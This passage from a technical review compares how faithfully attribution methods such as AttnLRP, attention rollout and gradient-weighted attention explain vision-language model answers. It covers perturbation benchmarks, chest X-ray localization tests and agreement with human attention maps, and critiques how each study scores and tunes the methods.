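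The text scores for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE are hard to trust, because the random order scored −.633 when it should average about zero. Keeping a random half of the words has the same expected effect whether the other words were deleted or these were inserted. RePOPE's questions have similar wording, so a fixed random seed could have repeated one unlucky order thousands of times.

### A score for image and text together

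To deal with redundancy, Ky and colleagues propose a score that measures how much the top-ranked patches and the top-ranked words depend on each other. At each step they remove the top patches, the top words, or both, and compute

$$\text{interaction}_{\text{del}} = f_{\text{both removed}} - f_{\text{patches removed}} - f_{\text{words removed}} + f_{\text{original}}$$

They also start from a blurred image and a blank question, and add the same parts back:

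$$\text{interaction}_{\text{ins}} = f_{\text{both added}} - f_{\text{patches added}} - f_{\text{words added}} + f_{\text{blank}}$$

The final score is the average of the two, taken over all the steps. These invented confidences in "Yes" show one step for the tennis photograph:

| | Neither | Patches only | Words only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
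| Added to the blank input | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Removing the racket's patches causes a drop of 0.30, and removing the words "tennis racket" causes a drop of 0.40. Removing both causes a drop of 0.50 instead of 0.70, because the patches are of little use without the words that specify what to look for. In the second row, the patches alone add 0.05 and the words alone add 0.10, but together they add 0.50. The score for this step is 0.275.

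Three extreme cases show what the score rewards. Suppose that confidence is always 0 or 1, and that the map ranks all the evidence at the top:

| What the model needs for its answer | Interaction score |
|---|---|
| Both the image evidence and the words | 1 |
| The words alone | 0 |
| Either one | −1 |

In the second case, the example drops out of the comparison, which handles a language prior sensibly. Ky and colleagues use the last case to show that image-only tests fail, yet their own score gives a correct map the worst result of the three. A random map would do better, because it takes more steps to remove or restore the evidence. The average scores in the benchmark are all positive, so this case probably doesn't dominate there, but the score doesn't solve the problem of redundancy in general.

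The score approximates the Shapley interaction index, which averages the same difference over many combinations of the remaining inputs. To check the approximation, Ky and colleagues divided the remaining patches and words into six mixed groups and computed the index exactly for 200 examples. The score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the exact index and took 11 seconds per example instead of 281.

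Some of this agreement is built in, because the score and the index both use the combination with all six groups present and the one with none, which together carry two sevenths of the index's weight. The check also tests only the arithmetic, not whether the map with the higher index is more faithful. A faithful map should also credit evidence that works without any interaction.

### Results on the joint score

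The first column below gives the average interaction score. The other columns give each method's estimated advantage over the random order on each dataset, from a statistical model that accounts for differences between examples and between vision-language models.

| Method | Overall score | RePOPE | CVBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | .102 | .028 | .030 | .032 |
| Attention rollout | .101 | .022 | .034 | .037 |
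| Grad × Rollout | .099 | .013 | .040 | .041 |
| Gradient-times-input | .090 | .015 | .023 | .016 |
| Integrated gradients | .089 | .017 | .015 | .013 |
| Random order | .073 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random order gets well over half the score of the best method. Removing random parts of both inputs also breaks the connection between them. At the last step, every method has removed everything, so they all get the same value.

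Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful, but they count AttnLRP as one of these. The table doesn't show that gradient-weighted attention beats LRP. AttnLRP clearly beats Grad × Rollout on RePOPE but trails it on the other two datasets. Gradient-times-input also beats Grad × Rollout on RePOPE but falls well behind it on the other two.

AttnLRP's narrow overall lead depends on how the datasets are weighted. The overall scores are closer to the RePOPE results than an equally weighted average would be, presumably because RePOPE has more questions. If the three datasets had equal weight, Grad × Rollout and rollout would score about .109 and AttnLRP .107.

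The order also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL, AttnLRP beats Grad × Rollout on all three datasets. On LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, Grad × Rollout wins on both multiple-choice datasets. InternVL's scores are several times as large as Qwen2.5-VL's, so they affect the averages much more. On CVBench, for example, Grad × Rollout trails AttnLRP by .014 on Qwen2.5-VL but leads by .039 on InternVL.

AttnLRP scores higher than gradient-times-input in all nine combinations of model and dataset, though the margin on InternVL with CVBench is only .001. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that the LRP rules improve on the plain gradient. It applies only to patches and words tested together, since gradient-times-input mostly scored higher in the image-only test.

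### How far to trust these differences

The score depends far more on the example than on the method. AttnLRP leads gradient-times-input by .012 overall, while each method's scores have a standard deviation of about .13 across examples. This doesn't mean the gap is due to chance, because much of the spread comes from differences between questions that affect all the methods.

The statistical tests give very small p-values because the benchmark has thousands of examples. The overall statistical model assumes that a method has the same advantage on every dataset and vision-language model, but the results contradict this. A small p-value is therefore weak evidence about which method would perform best on a fourth vision-language model.

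Ky and colleagues also had to leave the gamma-rule out of the vision encoder when running AttnLRP, because it produced invalid numbers that tuning couldn't fix. They acknowledge that this probably affected AttnLRP's image maps. The image-only results are therefore a fair test only of this version of AttnLRP, which might perform differently with a working gamma-rule.

They also reimplemented or heavily adapted every method except Token Activation Map (TAM). This puts the methods on an equal footing, but any mistake in their code would look like a weakness of the method. They ran integrated gradients with only five steps along its path, which is very few given how unstable the method is around LayerNorm.

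Finally, it isn't clear which InternVL model was tested. The main text names InternVL-3.5-2B, but the appendix gives the checkpoint as InternVL2-2B, an earlier model. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods within the benchmark, but it makes the InternVL results harder to reproduce or compare with those in other papers.

### Longer answers on newer models

*Tracing the Evidence* tests AttnLRP and attention rollout on Qwen3-VL-8B as baselines for its own method, VTRACE. It includes neither gradient-times-input nor gradient-weighted attention, so it can only settle part of the comparison. These are its results for removing image patches alone, on six visual reasoning benchmarks:

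| Benchmark | Insertion, AttnLRP | Insertion, rollout | Deletion, AttnLRP | Deletion, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | .563 | .539 | .384 | .439 |
| MathVista | .599 | .584 | .358 | .394 |
| MMMU | .612 | .627 | .419 | .444 |
| MMMU-Pro | .593 | .604 | .413 | .444 |
| MathVerse | .610 | .624 | .360 | .384 |
| VisualPuzzles | .531 | .525 | .324 | .380 |

AttnLRP has the better (lower) deletion score on all six benchmarks but the better insertion score on only three. It leads on all six, by .010 to .079, when the deletion score is subtracted from the insertion score. Its deletion score is also better for both correct and incorrect answers on the three benchmarks where the paper separates them.

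The order changes on InternVL3.5-8B, where rollout ranks first on insertion on all three benchmarks and on deletion on two of them. Ky and colleagues also found rollout ahead of AttnLRP on InternVL when they removed only image patches. The two groups used different code and shared only one dataset, MMStar, so an implementation error is a less likely explanation for the matching results.

The absolute numbers aren't comparable between the two papers because *Tracing the Evidence* scores the model's whole response, including its written reasoning, instead of one answer token. The reasoning stays in the input as image patches are removed, so once the text mentions a racket, later words may stay likely without the image.

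The paper also rescales each curve so that the original image counts as 1 and the fully blurred image as 0. If blurring the whole image lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.88, the rescaled curve still runs from 1 to 0. This removes the limit that language priors put on how far a curve can fall, which may help explain why the methods differ clearly here. But it also makes tiny, noisy changes count as much as large ones.

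Another adjustment prevents deletion curves from rising and insertion curves from falling. If confidence drops by chance during deletion and then recovers, the curve stays at the low point. Even a random order would therefore tend to get a higher insertion score than deletion score, and the paper's main results don't include a random order to show how much higher.

### Image patches that rank below words

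When *Tracing the Evidence* ranks image patches and words in a single list, existing methods put very few patches near the top. In one example, the model correctly counts two dogs, but the ten highest-ranked tokens from two of the baseline methods include no image patches. Many of those tokens are option letters and punctuation. VTRACE puts seven patches in its top ten.

A method can rank individual patches low without undervaluing the image as a whole. Suppose the image receives 60% of the relevance, spread over 600 patches, and the question receives 40%, spread over 20 words. The average patch then gets 0.1% and the average word gets 2%, so the words fill the top of the list. This order can be right if the aim is to predict the effect of removing one token.

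VTRACE corrects the balance by measuring how much the log-probability of the response falls when it blanks out the whole image ($D_I$), the whole question ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). The image's contribution is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

and the formula for the text swaps $D_I$ and $D_T$. If the three drops are 1, 3 and 5, the image contributes 1.5 and the text 3.5. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores so that they make up 30% of the total. The order of the patches among themselves stays the same, so this step has no effect on an image-only test. AttnLRP or gradient-times-input could use the same correction if their scores were first made non-negative.

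The correction helps only a little: VTRACE's average insertion score for patches and words together rises from .602 to .610, and its deletion score improves from .200 to .187. Tracing evidence through the written reasoning matters much more. Without that step, the insertion score is .470 and the deletion score is .273.

The joint test also shows that AttnLRP's strength is in ranking words. On InternVL3.5-8B, rollout ranks the patches better, but when words are ranked along with patches, AttnLRP does better on both insertion and deletion on all three benchmarks. Ky and colleagues found a similar pattern on LLaVA-1.5, where AttnLRP ranked words well and patches poorly. A good result for AttnLRP on a joint test is therefore weak evidence that its heat map over the image is right.

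### Blocking whole regions

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* removes evidence without editing the photograph. It uses features from a separate vision model to group the visual tokens into 16 to 128 regions, such as an object or a block of text. To remove a region, it stops every later position from attending to that region's tokens in all layers. It measures the region's effect as the resulting fall in the log-probability of a piece of the model's reasoning.

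The study tests four reasoning models on mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. One measure is the rank correlation between a method's region scores and the actual effects. The other is the fall in log-probability after blocking the five highest-ranked regions. A fall of 0.89, for instance, leaves 41% of the original probability. The averages for the four models fall in these ranges:

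| Method | Rank correlation | Fall after blocking the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .29–.31 | .10–.15 |
| Average raw attention | .40–.41 | .29–.35 |
| Size of the gradient | .62–.64 | .76–.84 |
| AttnLRP | .69–.71 | .84–.91 |

In a further comparison, attention rollout scores .41 and .32 averaged over all the models, barely better than raw attention and far below AttnLRP. LibraGrad, the gradient repair by Mehri and colleagues, scores .66 and .85.

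AttnLRP's large lead over rollout here contrasts with the InternVL results. The tests use different models and target scores, but the use of regions may also contribute to the difference. Summing scores within a region cancels much of the noise between neighbouring patches, so if AttnLRP's maps identify the right objects but are noisy for individual patches, it should do well on regions and poorly on patches. Summing AttnLRP's scores over regions first might therefore give better results on images.

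The study's InputGrad baseline, according to its formula, takes the size of the gradient without multiplying it by the input, so the study doesn't test gradient-times-input. In the printed formula for AttnLRP, relevance passes only through the value vectors, as in CP-LRP. The code may differ from the formula, so it is unclear which LRP variant produced these results.

The random scores have a rank correlation of .30 with the actual effects, although the expected value is zero. This is probably because the study adds up the token scores in each region. Regions with more tokens get higher random scores, and blocking a larger region also tends to have a larger effect. Region size could raise the other methods' correlations in the same way, so they are best compared with .30 rather than zero.

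### Authors who test their own methods

VTRACE has the best image-only scores on all six benchmarks in the paper that introduces it. The streaming study's own method, VSTREAM, matches or beats AttnLRP on most averages, but its developers trained it to predict the effects of blocking regions, which is what the test measures. Both results are hard to trust fully until other researchers replicate them.

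The comparison between AttnLRP and rollout is less exposed to this problem, because both are baselines in these two papers and neither team gains much if one beats the other. A quick implementation is still more likely to hurt AttnLRP, which may need different rules and constants for each vision encoder, than rollout, which has almost nothing to tune. However, AttnLRP's developers chose their gamma values using perturbation tests, which could inflate its scores in their own results.

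Ky and colleagues have no attribution method of their own in the benchmark, but they would benefit from showing that image-only tests fail and that their interaction score works. Both sets of results are therefore worth considering, not only the set they recommend.

### Images unlike the training data

All these tests use inputs that were rare or absent in the model's training data. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unusual input.

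Blurring keeps the colours and general lighting. A blurred tennis court is still a large green or blue area with pale lines, which may be enough for the model to guess that there is a racket. Blurred patches next to sharp ones also create edges that don't exist in the scene. Replacing words with padding tokens leaves gaps in the question, which makes the input just as unusual.

These artefacts may favour some methods over others. Blurring scattered patches creates far more artificial edges than blurring one connected region of the same size. A speckled map could therefore score well on deletion partly by damaging the whole image, while a smooth map has the advantage on insertion. The results in *Tracing the Evidence* are consistent with this. Across four models, AttnLRP beats rollout in 13 of 15 image-only comparisons on deletion but in only five on insertion.

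Blocking attention avoids the artificial edges, but tokens outside the racket's region may still carry information about the racket from the vision encoder. The softmax also redistributes the blocked attention among the remaining tokens, which changes how much the model draws on them.

As a control, the test can be rerun with each map shifted to a random position in the photograph, wrapping around at the edges. This would help separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of damaging the image. The shifted map is as speckled or smooth as the original, so it creates about as many artificial edges, but it no longer marks the same evidence. A method should get credit only for how much its real map outperforms the shifted one.

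## Do the highlighted regions match the evidence, and does that settle the matter?

A localization test provides evidence about faithfulness only if the model used the marked region, and most studies assume it did. Xiong and colleagues checked this assumption for chest X-rays. On two of their three datasets, none of the 11 existing methods they tested matched the marked region better than a box around the whole image would have.

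None of the studies of generated answers below ran gradient-times-input, so they offer no direct localization comparison of all three families.

### How the chest X-ray study checks its regions

Xiong and colleagues start from three collections of X-rays in which experts drew boxes around findings such as an enlarged heart. They turn each finding into a question, "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", and put it to six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and MedGemma families. For each model, a question must pass three checks:

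1. The model answers the original question correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image-editing model, repaints the inside of the box so that the finding is gone, and the answer flips.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the box, once with the prompt "No [finding]" and once with "No abnormality", and the answer stays the same both times.

The 6,170 questions and six models make about 37,000 combinations, of which 1,880 pass all three checks when the models answer directly. Many correct answers fail the second or third check. On the ImaGenome collection, Gemma3-4B answers 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% pass all three.

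One reason may be that every question is about a finding the experts marked, so the correct answer should always be "Yes". A model that always says "Yes" would be right every time, and repainting the box wouldn't change its answer. For some questions, the answer may also stay the same because RadEdit didn't remove the finding convincingly. Even so, an expert's box is weak evidence of what a model used until someone checks it.

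### What the methods scored

To compare a map with the experts' boxes, Xiong and colleagues keep the top tenth of the map's non-zero values and draw a box around each connected patch of at least 16 pixels. The table gives intersection-over-union ("overlap") and precision as percentages averaged over the models. Occlusion slides a black square over the image and records how the output changes. RISE does something similar with random masks.

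| Method | Overlap, ImaGenome | Overlap, VinDR-CXR | Overlap, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Precision, VinDR-CXR | Precision, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 44.8 | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 46.4 | 15.1 | 33.9 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 60.3 | 22.1 | 44.0 |
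| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 50.4 | 14.2 | 33.8 |
| LRP | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 22.6 | 3.4 | 11.8 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 1.6 | 9.3 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the best overlap in the table on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but this is misleading. Its recall is at least 99.9% on all three datasets, and its overlap nearly equals its precision. This is what happens when the predicted box covers all or nearly all of the image. In that case, its precision is the share of the image that the experts' boxes cover, about 39%, 8% and 23% on the three datasets.

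The tuning may have caused this. Xiong and colleagues used a single layer for this method and chose it by average overlap on 144 separate PadChest-GR questions. A whole-image box beats every other existing method on PadChest-GR, so this procedure would favour a layer that produces one. A nearly flat map or a mistake in the code could have the same effect. Whatever the cause, the result is weak evidence about gradient-weighted attention that combines layers.

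Precision is more informative here. A small box placed at random would have a precision close to the share of the image that the experts marked. Occlusion is well above that on every dataset, and integrated gradients, RISE and Grad-CAM are above it by smaller margins. LRP and attention rollout are far below it, so they did worse than chance. Their maps may highlight image borders or other uninformative patches. The conversion to boxes could also explain the low scores, since a map made of tiny specks would lose all of them and score zero.

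The LRP result can't be extended to CP-LRP or AttnLRP because Xiong and colleagues don't state which rules their version of LRP uses. They cite the original 2015 method and describe their version as passing attention-based relevance backwards. Integrated gradients is the closest method to gradient-times-input in the study, but it averages gradients along a path, so its scores can't stand in for gradient-times-input scores.

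Xiong and colleagues also tuned the threshold for each method and model, which raised the average overlap of integrated gradients from 13.2 to 26.4 and that of occlusion from 20.4 to 25.8. Gradient-weighted attention, whose boxes cover the whole image, averages 26.3 on the same questions. The tuned thresholds mostly made the highlighted regions larger, which improves overlap even when the map is no better at locating the evidence.

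MedFocus, the paper's own method, has the best overlap on all three datasets, at 54.3, 14.9 and 33.0. It blacks out one anatomical region at a time and picks the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the answer. It chooses from 11 regions that ImaGenome defines, which probably helps it most on that dataset. On VinDR-CXR, it beats occlusion by only 1.2 points, and occlusion has the higher precision. Like the filter, both methods measure what happens when part of the image changes, so it makes sense that they do well.

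### LRP and gradient-weighted attention on generated captions

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*. They had Qwen2-VL-2B write captions and used CP-LRP, AttnLRP, Grad-Rollout and other methods to explain individual words. For words that name an object, they measured how much the thresholded map overlapped with the object's outline.

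For words such as "with", the score measures how much of the image stays below a threshold, on the assumption that such words need little visual evidence. This protocol comes from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which introduced the method TAM. The table gives both scores in percent, and higher is better.

| Method | Objects, COCO Caption | Objects, GranDf | Objects, OpenPSG | Function words, COCO Caption |
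|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 9.9 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 54.0 |
| AttnLRP | 9.9 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 52.4 |
| Grad-Rollout | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 99.5 |
| Attention rollout | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 96.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.5 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 62.8 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 18.7 | 26.3 | 68.4 |
| ERCR (their own method) | 29.4 | 23.3 | 29.2 | 91.6 |

Both LRP variants score far higher than Grad-Rollout on objects. They barely differ from each other, so whether relevance flows through the queries and keys seems to matter little for finding an object's outline. Grad-Rollout's scores suggest that its thresholded maps are almost empty, because an empty map would score 0 on objects and 100 on function words. As in the benchmark by Ky and colleagues, the method's name doesn't identify which formula was used.

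TAM and ERCR do best on objects. They apply the model's output layer to each visual token's internal vector and read off the logit of a word such as "racket". This shows where in the image the model represents "racket", which is close to what a comparison with an object outline measures. However, it doesn't show whether the position that produced the answer used information from those tokens.

Liang and colleagues also ran a deletion test. Removing the top 10% of the image lowered the log-probability of the word by 1.21 for ERCR and 0.94 for TAM, so these maps find regions that matter. They didn't test the LRP variants or Grad-Rollout this way, so we don't know whether the ranking in the table would hold.

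The function-word score is also open to dispute. In "a man with an umbrella", the model may need to see the man's hand on the umbrella to choose "with". *GLIMPSE* keeps function words when it combines its maps because these words often produce clean and meaningful maps, which the TAM protocol would count as errors.

### Agreement with human attention

GLIMPSE's tests use Qwen2.5-VL-32B and VQA-HAT, a dataset of heat maps that people produced while answering questions about images. The tests cover open-ended questions with maps from at least three people. The baselines include gradient-weighted attention and attention rollout, but not LRP or gradient-times-input.

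One measure is the rank correlation between the method's map and the averaged human map. The other, normalized scanpath saliency (NSS), rescales the method's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the 5% of the image with the most human attention. On both measures, 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last two columns give deletion and insertion areas for the top 30% of patches, with confidence rescaled to 1 for the original image and 0 for the blurred image.

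| Map | NSS | Rank correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 | .723 | .249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 | .901 | .133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 | .782 | .251 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 | .896 | .194 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | .719 | .321 |
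| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | .617 | .424 |
| Human attention | – | – | .589 | .502 |

The results depend heavily on which layers are used. Gradient-weighted attention does worse than chance when it combines all the layers, but it is the best baseline when it uses only the last 12. GLIMPSE's NSS falls to −0.210 without its extra weight on late layers. GLIMPSE uses the settings that scored best, apparently on the same data, so its lead may be somewhat inflated.

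Localization and perturbation give nearly the same ranking of the methods here. The human map beats every method on both perturbation measures, so people tend to look at regions that matter to this model, and none of the methods found the best possible ranking of the patches. Some of the human map's advantage may come from smoothness, since averaging several people's maps gives large connected regions.

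Attention rollout does poorly in all three studies, although it came first in most of the image-only removal tests by Ky and colleagues. The difference between localization and removal tests can't fully explain this discrepancy, because rollout also does poorly in GLIMPSE's own removal test. The studies also differ in model, code and answer length.

### Results on CLIP

CLIP-type models don't generate an answer token. In the OpenCLIP test by Bousselham and colleagues, gradient-weighted attention had an overlap of 47.5% and beat LRP.

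*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) tests a gradient-weighted attention method, which it calls GAME, on 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The method does passably in the pointing game, where the highest point of the map falls on the object in 47% of cases, but very badly on overlap with the object's outline, which averages only 8.9%. Another paper reports an overlap score of 47.5% for a version of much the same method. Overlap scores from different papers aren't comparable, because they depend on the model, the images, the threshold and whether the score also counts correctly labelled background.

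### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

*Revisiting LRP* reports two tests that rank AttnLRP and PA-LRP in opposite orders on the image classifier DeiT-Tiny. PA-LRP adds relevance for each patch's position. AttnLRP does better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, with an area of 2.8 against 3.6 (lower is better). PA-LRP does better when the maps are compared with object outlines, with an overlap of 55.9% against 52.9%. AttnLRP's maps pick out a few specific patches, while the positional relevance spreads over the whole object.

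Suppose the tennis photograph has ten patches and the racket covers patches 1 to 5. The model uses only patches 1 and 5, and removing either one lowers its confidence in "Yes" by 0.4. A smooth map gives its highest score to the middle of the racket. A scattered map finds both patches that matter but ranks a speck of noise in the sky, at patch 8, above them.

| | Smooth map | Scattered map |
|---|---|---|
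| Highlighted patches, highest first | 3, 4, 2, 1, 5 | 8, 1, 5 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Overlap with the racket | 5/5 = 100% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Confidence after removing 0 to 5 patches | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Deletion area over all ten patches (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The smooth map does better than the scattered map on the pointing game but worse on the deletion test. It would still do better, by 100% to 67%, on a stricter pointing game that counts every highlighted point as a hit or a miss, like the one in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). The smooth map better shows which object the model used, while the scattered map better shows which parts of that object it used.

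Coarse maps have a similar advantage. If a map has one score per visual token, each highlighted token fills a square of the image, and a few neighbouring squares can cover most of a box. A pixel-level map may have the same total relevance in the box, but spread over isolated dots. Thresholding then leaves gaps, and a rule that discards small spots, like the one in the chest X-ray study, can delete the dots.

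Removing negative evidence can also improve a map's result in the pointing game but make it worse at predicting the effect of deletion. Suppose two neighbouring racket patches contribute 4 and −3 to the logit of "Yes", and two neighbouring court patches contribute 1 each. If software smooths the map by averaging each pair, the racket patches get 0.5 each and the court patches get 1 each, so the map points to the court and misses the racket. If it sets negative values to zero before averaging, the racket patches get 2 each and the map points to the racket. But if the contributions add up, deleting the racket pair lowers the logit by 1 and deleting the court pair lowers it by 2, so the map that kept the negative values predicts deletion better.

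Some maps do well in localization tests because they highlight prominent objects regardless of the question. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that pointing at the centre of the image is surprisingly accurate on ImageNet photographs, so a localization study should include a centre-point baseline. Asking about two different objects in the same photograph is a stronger check, because a map that doesn't change with the question can't point to the right object both times.

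Finally, the model may use evidence that people didn't mark. In one of GLIMPSE's examples, the model is asked what type of court a tennis photograph shows, and it correctly answers clay. People looked mainly at the player, while the map highlights the orange surface and the lines. The map agrees poorly with human attention, but the surface and the lines are surely better evidence for that answer than the player.

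Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, found similar cases among wrong answers. They asked people to answer questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" and choose the three of 144 patches that most influenced their answer. The researchers' method, which estimates each patch's effect from many masked versions of the image, usually agreed with people's choices. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, its top patch was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest human choice.

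In one case, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered that an image contained a car, and the map highlighted a truck. If the truck led to that answer, the map is right, but a localization test can't confirm it because the image has no car for annotators to box. When the model correctly answered that an object was absent, the maps spread over the whole image. Localization tests have no target region for these answers either.

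### What a checked region can show

If an answer depends on a region, a map that gives the region no credit has missed something important. This is the strongest conclusion that the chest X-ray benchmark supports, and it requires checking that the answer depends on the region inside the box. Without that check, a miss may mean that the method failed or that the model used something else.

Research on VQA-HAT shows how easily people can confuse a fault in the explanation method with a real difference between where models and people look. According to GLIMPSE, an earlier study found a rank correlation of −0.20 between that study's maps and human attention, and concluded that vision-language models look at different regions from people. GLIMPSE's own correlation of 0.25 suggests that the earlier method may have been at fault, although the two studies used different models and possibly different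 questions.

Even when the region has been checked, attribution outside the box isn't necessarily an error. Suppose a model judges that a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, and the box covers only the heart. Repainting the heart at a normal size changes the answer, but repainting everything outside the box may leave the chest just as wide and the answer unchanged, so the question passes the filter. A faithful map would still assign some relevance to the edges of the chest, which would lower its precision. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the box must be necessary for the answer but need not be the only evidence.

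The box also doesn't show which of its parts the model used. If a small shadow in one corner determines the answer, a map that highlights only the shadow has low recall and low overlap with the box. Xiong and colleagues' scores are therefore better for detecting methods that miss the box entirely than for ranking methods that all highlight part of it.

The result of the check also applies only to the model tested, so a box that is valid for one model may not be valid for another. On ImaGenome, 20% of the questions pass for MedGemma-4B and 4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For some models, very little data remains. On VinDR-CXR, only 30 of the 2,108 questions pass for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.
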